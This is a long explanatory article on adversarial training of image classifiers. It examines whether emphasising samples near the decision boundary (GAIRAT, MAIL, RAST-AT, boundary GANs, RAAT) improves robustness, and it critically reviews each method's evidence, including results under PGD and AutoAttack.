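# Boundary samples and data diversity in adversarial training

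## Adversarial training, decision boundaries and data diversity

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, resistant to small malicious changes in its inputs. During training, an attack alters each input to fool the network in its current state, and the network then learns from the altered input with the correct label. *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists applications from malware detection to medical image segmentation, though much of the basic research uses small photographs of animals and vehicles.

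Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and training data are finite, so it matters which samples are emphasised most. Many methods favour samples close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. This can leave the rest of the data underrepresented, and researchers disagree about how much harm that does.

### The boundary and the budget

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score. If each input were only two numbers, the boundary would be a line. CIFAR-10, the standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the boundary is a surface in a 3,072-dimensional space.

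A sample's margin is its distance from being misclassified. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the length of the shortest change that moves the sample onto the boundary. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so researchers run an attack that looks for a small change that fools the network, and use the length of that change as an upper bound. Another measure, which takes less computation, is the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the runner-up. The two measures can disagree badly, because multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing the predictions or the boundary.

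An adversarial example is an input altered within a set limit, called the perturbation budget (ε), so that the classifier gets it wrong. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 colour values in an image change at once, each by at most 8 up or down on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the straight-line (L2) length of the whole change, and budgets of the two kinds are not interchangeable. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

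### The objective, and one step of the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* and *y* for an input and its label, δ for a change from the allowed set 𝒮, and *L* for the loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The inner part looks for the change that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that damage small on average over the data distribution 𝒟. (Training only ever has a finite sample from 𝒟, and much of the later disagreement is about what that sample should look like.)

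For the inner part the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, such as 105. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. Only its sign counts, so the value moves by the full step size α. Mądry and colleagues used a step of 2 on CIFAR-10, which takes the value to 107. The image's other 3,071 values move at the same time by the same rule. If the next gradient also points up, the step would take the value to 109, so the projection Π returns it to 108. After seven such steps the network trains on the result, so each update takes about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.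 The attack starts afresh the next time the photograph is used, because the weights have changed.

PGD may not find the change that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that gradient methods won't easily find changes that are much worse. The network they trained against PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly.

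They also found that network size matters. A robust boundary has to keep a whole box around each sample on the correct side, which requires a more complicated surface than separating the samples alone. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input. A network that uses its capacity to fit one part of the boundary may therefore have too little left for other parts.

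### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote the robust error as a sum:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the chance that the classifier gets an unaltered input wrong. The boundary error is the chance that it gets the input right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push it across.

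Natural accuracy and robustness can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example where inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push it across. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

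Their training method, TRADES, turns the sum into a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))$$

The clean term compares the prediction with the label. The boundary term compares the prediction on the input with the prediction on its attacked version *x′*, which pushes the boundary away from the data. With more than two classes, the boundary term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a rival loss, objects that with many classes this term comes to depend mostly on classes whose probability is near zero. The weight 1/λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. In a sweep on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 gave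 50.6% and 81.7%, a much larger loss on unaltered images for each point gained under attack.

The boundary term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. The boundary error counts inputs, so it depends on where the data lie as well as where the boundary is. A stretch of boundary with no inputs near it adds nothing to the error, however crooked it is.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and overfitting

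Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be stated because a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can be weak when a network's scores are very large, because the probabilities then round to 0 and 1 and the gradient that PGD follows vanishes. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant, which restored a usable gradient without changing any prediction.

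Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for small changes that cross the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein retested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. Plain adversarial training was among the few defences that nobody had defeated. AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark. A gain of one or two percentage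 points measured only with PGD is weak evidence of improved robustness unless it also holds under AutoAttack.

There is a second trap, which has to do with when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and watched its robust accuracy on test images peak at 56.8%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then slide to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This is robust overfitting. It also appeared on three other image collections and with TRADES. Simply keeping the best checkpoint brought plain PGD training level with the published TRADES result, so a good part of the progress claimed since 2017 had come from stopping at the right time. (The peak is a little flattering, since they read it off the test images themselves.)

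Rice and colleagues tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting, including regularisation and several ways of distorting or blending training images, and none beat early stopping. The only partial exception was adding unlabelled images, which gave better models at some points in training and much worse ones at others. Robust learning seems to need more data than ordinary learning, so later methods, described by Zhao and colleagues, train on synthetic images from diffusion models, and they improve further when the diffusion models do.

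### Near the boundary, hard, atypical, mislabelled

A boundary sample is a training sample close to a particular model's decision boundary. Another model, or the same model ten epochs later, may have different boundary samples. Studies also differ in how they measure closeness. Some use distance to the boundary, others use the gap between class probabilities, and geometry-aware weighting counts the PGD steps an attack needs to succeed.

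Boundary samples only partly overlap with difficult samples, though people often treat the two as the same. A hard sample is one that the model learns late or with high loss, so hardness depends on the course of training. An atypical sample has few others like it in the data distribution, regardless of the model. A mislabelled sample has the wrong label because of an annotator's error.

A clear, typical photograph of a cat mislabelled as "dog" has a high loss for most of training, even though it lies deep among the other cats and far from any decision boundary. A large enough network eventually memorises it by forming a small "dog" region around it, which puts the photograph right next to the boundary. A hairless cat may be rare but easy for the network to classify. A typical tabby can end up near the boundary because it looks rather like a terrier at 32 × 32 pixels.

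Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lay considerably closer to their networks' decision boundaries than correctly classified ones, under both ordinary and adversarial training. They suggest that the loss penalises misclassification, which moves the boundary towards those images. If that is right, a method that favours boundary samples will also select images the model misclassifies, including some that annotators mislabelled, unless it filters them out.

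### Coverage, diversity, count and balance

Coverage is how completely the training samples represent the regions where the data distribution has mass. Diversity is how much the samples differ from one another under a stated measure. Copying every image doubles the sample count but doesn't increase coverage or diversity. Class balance means that each class has a similar number of samples, but a balanced set can still lack diversity within a class, for example if every cat image shows the same cat.

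Coverage and diversity are the pair most easily taken for one thing. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 8, all equally likely, and the class changes at 4. Here are three training sets, each with four samples, two per class:

| Training set | Samples | Average distance between two samples | Farthest an input can be from a sample | Gap in which the boundary could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
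| Extremes | 0, 1, 7, 8 | 5.0 | 3 | 6 |
| Near the boundary | 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |

The sets are equal in size and balance. The set of extremes is the most diverse by average distance, but it covers the inputs worse than the even set because it has no samples in the middle. If diversity is measured by the smallest distance between two samples instead, the even set is the most diverse, so the measure has to be stated. The set near the boundary is the least diverse and has no samples at either end, but it locates the boundary best, which is why boundary samples are attractive. However, the boundary on a line is one point, whereas among images it is an enormous surface, and samples near one part of it may give little information about the rest.

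Published usage is looser than these definitions. Zhao and colleagues count new photographs, synthetic images, cropping and even random starting points for the attack as ways to increase data diversity. But a new starting point only varies the attack on a photograph already in the training set, without adding any of the kinds of photograph that are missing.

### Where the boundary lies around real images

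Mickisch and colleagues tracked margins during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small grey images. Under ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then shrank. On Fashion-MNIST, it kept shrinking in late epochs, when accuracy had almost stopped changing. When they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the margin stayed much larger. The results were similar for training and test images. The measured margins are upper bounds, so part of any trend could come from the attack used to measure them.

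Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked in more directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images they searched for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They compared an ordinary network with one trained against changes of L2 length up to 0.5, so the figures do not carry over to the 8/255 case. Dividing their reported accuracies by each network's clean accuracy gives a count of images. In the ordinary network 98 of the 100 had a boundary within 0.25. In the adversarially trained one only 12 did; 28 had one within 0.5, and 60 within 1. (One sentence in the abstract reads as though adversarial training shortened these distances, but the measurements go the other way.)

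The ordinary network's boundary was close to most images in several directions. Even in the tenth direction, it lay within 0.25 of 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, which is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, and the training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did.

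In an ordinary network, nearly every photograph is close to the decision boundary by any absolute standard, so calling one "near the boundary" barely distinguishes it from the rest. The label becomes more informative after adversarial training has moved the boundary away from some images and not others, but it then reflects the training as much as the photographs.

Some researchers would focus adversarial training mainly on samples near the decision boundary, since an attacker can most easily push those across it. Others expect training on such samples to add little robustness. A third group thinks training has to cover the data distribution before focusing on the boundary can help.

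## The case for concentrating on samples near the boundary

The idea that a few samples near the boundary matter more than the rest is older than deep learning. A support vector machine, a classifier popular in the 1990s, separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. Only the samples at the edges of that gap determine the boundary, so retraining without the others leaves it unchanged. Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues cite this precedent in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), where they apply the idea to adversarial training and base a method, GAIRAT, on it.

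### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that adversarial training leaves a network short of capacity, because the network has to classify every permitted alteration of a photograph correctly as well as the original. With a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so one photograph has roughly 17^3,072 permitted versions. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping the network's output nearly constant across all of them uses up capacity that would otherwise be plentiful.

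To show this, they trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Under ordinary training, ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, can fit every unaltered training image. Under adversarial training, neither it nor the larger networks reached zero error on the attacked training images, and adding many parameters lowered that error only modestly. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, ResNet-18 could barely fit even the unaltered images. This is good evidence that fitting attacked images takes a large network, long training, or both. It doesn't show whether these networks were too small or trained too briefly, and they accept that enough extra epochs would also lower the error.

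The paper next claims that samples near the boundary, which it calls attackable, are easier for an attack to flip than distant ones, which it calls guarded. This is close to true by definition, since an attack can succeed only if the boundary lies within the attack's budget. To illustrate the claim, the paper counts the attack steps needed to flip each of 1,000 training images per class, and plots the network's ten output scores in two dimensions. Images that flip in few steps mostly lie where two classes meet, and cats and dogs overlap more than cats and ships. But the plot shows output scores rather than inputs, and an image with nearly tied scores will land near the dividing line in any plot of scores.

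The third premise is that attackable samples do the most to shape the boundary. The support vector machine is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its guarantee holds for a model whose features stay fixed during training. In a deep network, every sample, near or far, also helps shape the internal features the network uses to draw its boundary.

The final argument is that equal weighting wastes effort on images the network can already defend, called guarded images. In a ResNet-18 run, their number grew during training, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first dropped, until attackable images were a small minority. The average loss then came mostly from guarded images, and Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to this.

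They argue that adversarial training needs information from outside the loss to distinguish important images from unimportant ones. The loss might seem sufficient, since an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a small loss and hardly changes the weights. But the attack picks the highest-loss version of every image, and the network learns to keep all of these losses from growing large. The size of the loss then no longer shows which images are important, which they call the blocking effect.

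The premise that capacity is scarce is hard to reconcile with the account of overfitting. During robust overfitting, a network is still improving on its attacked training images, so it has capacity left but uses it in ways that don't generalise. GAIRAT left higher error than equal weighting on attacked training images but lower error on test images attacked with PGD, as a regulariser would. It may help for that reason even if the scarce-capacity explanation is wrong.

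### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

GAIRAT measures closeness to the boundary by how long PGD takes to fool the current network. The attack runs for K steps, usually 10. Before each step the algorithm checks whether the network still classifies the image correctly, and if it does, a counter κ goes up by one. The attack doesn't stop when it succeeds, so the network still trains on the strongest version found. An image that the network misclassifies before any change gets κ = 0, and an image that PGD never flips gets κ = 10. (So does an image that flips only at the tenth step, because the check comes before the step.)

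A weight function then turns the count into a weight:

$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\,\kappa(x,y)/K)\big)}{2}$$

The constant λ, which shifts the curve, was 0 in the main experiment and −1 in some others. The lower value favours attackable images more strongly. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues chose this shape because it did better than the two alternatives they tried, but they don't settle which shape is best.

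Suppose λ = 0 and K = 10. PGD flips the model's prediction on a cat image early, with κ = 2, so the bracket comes to 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3. The hyperbolic tangent of 3 is 0.995, which gives a weight of 0.998. PGD never flips the prediction on a ship image, so κ = 10, the bracket comes to −5, and the weight is 0.000045. The cat image therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as the ship image.

GAIRAT then divides the weights in each batch by their sum. Suppose a batch of 128 images holds 28 like the cat and 100 like the ship. Each cat-like image gets 3.6% of the total weight, compared with 0.8% under equal weighting, and the 100 ship-like images together get less than 0.02%. With this function, GAIRAT nearly discards the guarded images, and the network trains almost entirely on the 28 cat-like ones.

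The weighting starts after a burn-in period in which every image has a weight of 1, because the boundary of a barely trained network gives little information about which images will end up near it. The burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for a larger network.

Images that the network misclassifies outright get the highest weight. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues mention the option of discarding those that lie far from the boundary, but keep them. A mislabelled image would therefore get full weight in every epoch after the burn-in until the network memorised it.

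The results looked strong in 2020. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), a Wide ResNet (WRN-32-10) trained with sample weights kept 57.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 52.0% for plain adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.9% to 85.8%. Under a heavier PGD attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, the gain fell from 5.9 points to 4.3. The gain shrank more when the weights were added to TRADES, from 6.9 points under the lighter attack to 2.4 under the heavier one.

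A gain that disappears as the attack gets more thorough is a warning sign, and their own appendix contains two more. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which pushes a wrong class's score above the right one's instead of raising the usual loss, cut the accuracy of both the GAIRAT and the plain ResNet-18 to around 40%. Under AutoAttack, a network they trained with 500,000 extra images and some Carlini–Wagner examples reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the existing training recipe they had modified.

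### MAIL: a margin in probabilities

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), three of whom had also worked on GAIRAT, kept the premise that samples near the boundary deserve more weight but objected to using step counts to measure closeness. They argue that the count depends on the path the attack takes. For one image, ordinary PGD stalled at about the 14th step and had still not fooled the network after 50, so a step count would class the image as very safe. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network on the same image in about 15 steps. The count is also coarse. With ten steps it has only eleven possible values, and the highest one groups images that are truly safe with images on which PGD merely failed to find a successful attack.

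Their method, MAIL, instead uses the probability margin, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y;\theta) = \mathbf{p}_y(x;\theta) - \max_{j\neq y}\,\mathbf{p}_j(x;\theta)$$

If the network gives a cat 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the margin is 0.3. At a tie it is 0, and for a misclassified image it is negative. The weight before normalising is

$$\omega_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma\,(\mathrm{PM}_i-\beta)\big)$$

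where β sets the margin at which the weight passes one half and γ sets how sharply it changes there. MAIL also has a burn-in, of 74 epochs.

Wang and colleagues describe the margin as independent of the attack's path, which is true only when it is measured on the unaltered image. They got slightly better results measuring it on the attacked image. That margin depends on where PGD ended up, so a stalled attack will make an image look safer than it is. Because the margin is computed from probabilities, it also depends on the scale of the network's raw scores.

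The two measures can be compared because Wang and colleagues retrained every method themselves, five times each, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. The first three columns are for ResNet-18 and the last is for WRN-32-10.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
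| Plain adversarial training | 84.9 | 48.9 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| GAIRAT | 83.2 | 54.8 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| MAIL on plain training | 84.5 | 55.3 | 44.2 | 47.1 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| MAIL on TRADES | 81.8 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 53.9 |

GAIRAT gained 5.9 points under PGD but lost 11.5 under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues suspect obfuscated gradients, meaning that the network's gradients make PGD less effective without making the network harder to fool. A later test supports this, since PGD did much more damage to GAIRAT once the attacker multiplied the network's raw scores by a constant.

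MAIL repairs most of this damage, but when added to plain adversarial training it still doesn't beat equal weighting under AutoAttack on either network. It also did worse than equal weighting on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers (41.1% against 46.6%), and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (22.4% against 24.8%). The paper's support for boundary weighting comes from the TRADES version, which gained 2.5 points on ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the larger network, though it gained nothing on CIFAR-100. The capacity argument predicts a larger gain on the smaller network, but two networks are weak evidence. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell by more than two points on both networks, so some of the gain may be the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, which can also be had by increasing the weight of TRADES's boundary term.

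The weighting is much stronger in the plain training version than in the TRADES version. With the published settings for TRADES (γ = 2, β = 0), no image can count more than 7.4 times as much as another, and the weights apply only to the boundary term, so every image still contributes fully to the clean term. With the settings for plain training (γ = 10, β = −0.5), the ratio can exceed three million. An attacked image exactly on the boundary then gets a weight of 0.007, while one that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class gets 0.99, so these settings favour confidently misclassified images over those near the boundary. Only the milder weighting helped, but the two versions also use different losses, so the difference in weighting may not be the reason.

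Wang and colleagues also tried cruder weights on TRADES. A two-level rule, with a weight of 0.8 for images below a threshold margin and 0.2 for the rest, reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, practically the same as the smooth curve. A third rule, as printed in the paper, gives no weight to images below the threshold and more weight to images further above it. Robust accuracy fell to 43.4%, almost five points below unweighted TRADES. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the premise that a network needs its low-margin images, which is a weaker claim than that they deserve most of the effort.

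MAIL's developers acknowledge the danger that it gives mislabelled images too much weight. Hard examples in general may pose a similar danger. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) contains a theorem in which adding hard examples to the training set lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal examples.

### RAST-AT: keeping only what an attack can flip

If guarded images contribute little to training, there is little point in attacking or even labelling them. *Boosting adversarial training in safety-critical systems through boundary data selection* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out. The aim was to reduce the cost of labelling, since the object detector of a robotic arm that handles cards can need around 40,000 new labelled images a day.

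Their method, RAST-AT, starts from a model trained on a random 20% of the data. It then applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones, to each remaining image. If the attack changes the model's prediction, RAST-AT keeps the image and its altered version, and otherwise drops the image. This check uses only the model's predictions, so people only need to label the images it keeps. A threshold λ (unrelated to GAIRAT's constant) sets the largest step allowed, and a smaller threshold keeps only images closer to the boundary.

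On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and λ = 0.005, RAST-AT cut the data by 67% and the training time by 69%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points. On MNIST, λ = 0.05 cut the data by 96% and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Tighter thresholds did badly. At λ = 0.001, only about 18 of the 60,000 MNIST digits remained, and accuracy fell by 68 points. A set that small would do badly wherever its images came from, so a random subset of the same size would be a more informative comparison. Jia and colleagues instead compared RAST-AT with two other boundary criteria. It outperformed both, by the widest margin when the subsets were small.

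In that comparison, two methods with reasonable measures of closeness to the same model's boundary chose mostly different images, which is awkward for the whole approach. One was RAST-AT, and the other was a rival that picks images whose top two class probabilities are close, which is nearly MAIL's idea of a boundary sample. When each chose about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they shared only 712, or about a third.

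Part of the reason may be that a single step is a poor test of how close an image is to the boundary. Even at λ = 0.2, which allows a change of up to 51 on the 0–255 scale in every colour value, FGSM failed to change the predicted class of about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. These images were probably not all far from the boundary. A change of 0.2 in every value has an L2 length of about 11, and in the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary was much closer than that to nearly every image. FGSM probably stepped in an unhelpful direction or passed completely through a thin region of the wrong class.

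Jia and colleagues compared the robustness of RAST-AT with that of a fast form of adversarial training that also uses one-step attacks. RAST-AT matched it (75% against 74% under PGD) and trained in 69 seconds instead of 86. The attack was weak, with a budget of 4/255, and they seem to have generated the adversarial test images against the original model and then tested the retrained models on them. That would explain why full PGD training scored only 56% in the same table, well below both faster methods. The time savings are believable, but the robustness figures mean little without an attack on the retrained model.

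RAST-AT was also tested on a real robotic arm. An attacker put a printed pattern on a card to confuse the arm's detector, either to make the gripper miss the card or to steer it into a person's hand. RAST-AT selected 322 of 592 training images, and after retraining the gripper missed in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 19 of 20 before. Attacks aimed at the hand succeeded in 9 of 20 trials instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The abstract's claim to defend against 60% and 20% of attacks refers to these drops in percentage points. The test shows that adversarial training helped the arm, but not whether selecting images did, because the detector was never adversarially retrained on all 592 images for comparison.

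### Boundary Conditional GAN: making new boundary samples

Selection can only use existing images. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, had earlier proposed generating new ones. They reason that any one attack explores only a few of the directions in which an image can be changed to fool a network, so a network trained against one attack often fails against another. They expect samples spread along the boundary to represent nearly all of those directions.

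They begin with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Theirs is conditional, so one can ask it for a cat or a ship. They add a penalty to the generator's loss:

$$L_{G_{KL}} = L_G + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_G(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}(y)\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x)\big)\big]$$

The first part keeps the images realistic and true to their label. The second is small when the existing classifier P_θ gives all the classes equal probability, as the uniform distribution 𝒰 does. The classifier then trains on the generated images and their labels alongside real images.

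With two classes, a point with an even prediction lies on the boundary, and Sun and colleagues show generated samples gathering there in a demonstration with two clouds of points. With ten classes, the penalty is zero only when all ten are tied. Suppose a classifier gives an image 49.6% for "cat", 49.6% for "dog" and 0.1% for each of the other eight. This is an ideal boundary sample, yet its penalty is 3.4, not much below the 3.9 for an image with 99.1% for "cat" and 0.1% for each of the rest. So the penalty mostly pushes the generator towards images that look like nothing in particular, rather than towards the boundary between cats and dogs.

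Sun and colleagues reported that a ResNet-18 trained with their method had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 80.9% on unaltered images, 80.2% under PGD and 80.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their PGD-trained network scored 76.2%, 38.9% and 34.4% on the same tests. The figures for their own method are very hard to believe. In the AutoAttack comparison that Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues published later, the best network kept 62.6%, with a larger design and half a million extra images. An attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point has most likely failed. Sun and colleagues also measured the average size of the smallest change that fools each network, and theirs scored highest, at 2.00. But defensive distillation, an older method, scored 1.84 even though the Carlini–Wagner attack cut its accuracy to zero, so the search used for this measure evidently missed small changes that fool the network.

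The paper's lasting contributions are the idea of generating data with the boundary in mind and a remark near the end that robustness improved more when the generated samples were more diverse. The paper gives no figures for this remark.

### The premise since 2025

Researchers still build on the idea. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) saves computation by running PGD only on selected samples, such as those with small margins, and other researchers have recently looked for boundary samples by clustering a network's internal representations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls highly vulnerable samples crucial and warns that a badly set weighting can reduce their influence almost to zero, so that the network learns from the easiest ones. But its own method gives an image less weight as its loss rises, the opposite of what GAIRAT does.

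Two other recent papers describe the premise as the mainstream position. According to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), earlier researchers defined hard samples in different ways but broadly agreed that networks don't learn them well enough. Their remedies differed. GAIRAT and MAIL give these samples more weight, while MMA adapts the attack budget to each image and uses smaller changes for hard ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the reasoning behind the focus on boundary samples quite natural, since these samples should affect the boundary most and be the first affected when it is badly placed. Both papers then report experimental evidence against this view.

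## The case that samples near the boundary add little robustness

*Robust Alignment* found that attacking images near the boundary less during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness. If these images did the most to make a network robust, its robustness should have fallen. A larger body of work on hard examples also suggests that boundary samples add little, since leaving out the images that are hardest for a network to learn can make it slightly more robust. How much this work counts against boundary samples depends on how much the hardest images overlap with those near the boundary.

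### Weakening the attack near the boundary

*Robust Alignment* trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using PGD with the usual budget of 8/255. It divided the training images into three groups. Images that the network misclassified without an attack went into training unaltered. A correctly classified image counted as a boundary sample if an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, could fool the network. The remaining images were non-boundary samples.

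They then weakened the attack on one group at a time, either to 0.8/255 or to zero. Weakening it on boundary samples had "basically no influence" on robustness, and the mild attack improved clean accuracy. Doing the same on non-boundary samples severely damaged robustness. The paper shows these results as training curves, so readers have to judge by eye how little robustness changed in the boundary case.

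This experiment varied the strength of the attack but removed no images, so the boundary samples stayed in the training set with their labels. The team picked these samples because an attack of 0.8/255 works on them, so at that strength the network still trained on versions it misclassified. Those versions were only just past the boundary. The run without any attack is better evidence, because the network trained on boundary samples only in their original form. The team also concludes that changing the weights of boundary samples would matter little for robustness, but the experiment didn't vary weights.

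The boundary group may also have been very small. The team's PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified 82.9% of unaltered test images correctly, and 51.8% under a ten-step PGD attack with the full budget of 8/255. So about 31% of images flip at some point within that budget. If those flips were spread evenly, only about 3% of images would flip within the first tenth of the budget, though the share among training images could be different. Sparing a random 3% of images from attack would probably make little difference to robustness either, whereas the non-boundary group contained most of the training set. It would be fairer to compare the boundary group with a random group of the same size. Still, clean accuracy did change, so the boundary group was large enough to have some effect.

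The team argues that a boundary sample under full attack contains little that the network can learn and reuse. Suppose a photograph of a cat looks rather like a dog, and the attack makes it as dog-like as the budget allows. Ordinary adversarial training still pushes the network to answer "cat" with full confidence. The network can do so by bending the boundary around that one photograph, which makes the boundary more complicated and doesn't help with other cats. TE, an earlier method, was designed to address a similar concern and replaces some of the certainty in the labels with the network's own averaged predictions.

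From this the team derives an ideal that the network's internal representations should meet:

$$h_\theta(x+\mu\Delta)_\xi - h_\theta(x)_\xi = \mu\,\big(h_\theta(x')_\xi - h_\theta(x)_\xi\big)$$

Here Δ is the full adversarial change, which turns *x* into *x′*, μ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and *h* is the representation after layer ξ. Half of the change to the image should move the representation half as far. The network should keep the same predicted label, but it may represent the change to the image instead of learning to treat it as noise. Taken literally, this requires every layer to respond linearly along the direction of the attack. The team uses it as a guide and does not minimise it directly.

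Their training method, RAAT, attacks boundary samples with only 0.8/255 and adds a consistency term. For this term, they crop or flip a photograph in two ways, attack both versions and blend the results. The network's prediction on the blend should match the blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT scored 83.7% on unaltered images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain PGD training. But Cons-AT, an older method with a simpler consistency term and no special treatment of boundary samples, scored 83.4% and 47.7%. The 0.2-point difference under AutoAttack is about as large as the variation between runs. They also report that each part of RAAT helps when used alone, and that adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. So a network can be among the more robust ones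 even if it is attacked less near the boundary, but it is unclear how much of RAAT's gain comes from these weaker attacks.

Weaker attacks on vulnerable images don't guarantee good results either. MMA, for example, has an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.2% in the paper's comparison of published methods, about the same as GAIRAT's 37.7%, while plain PGD training with averaged weights has 49.9%.

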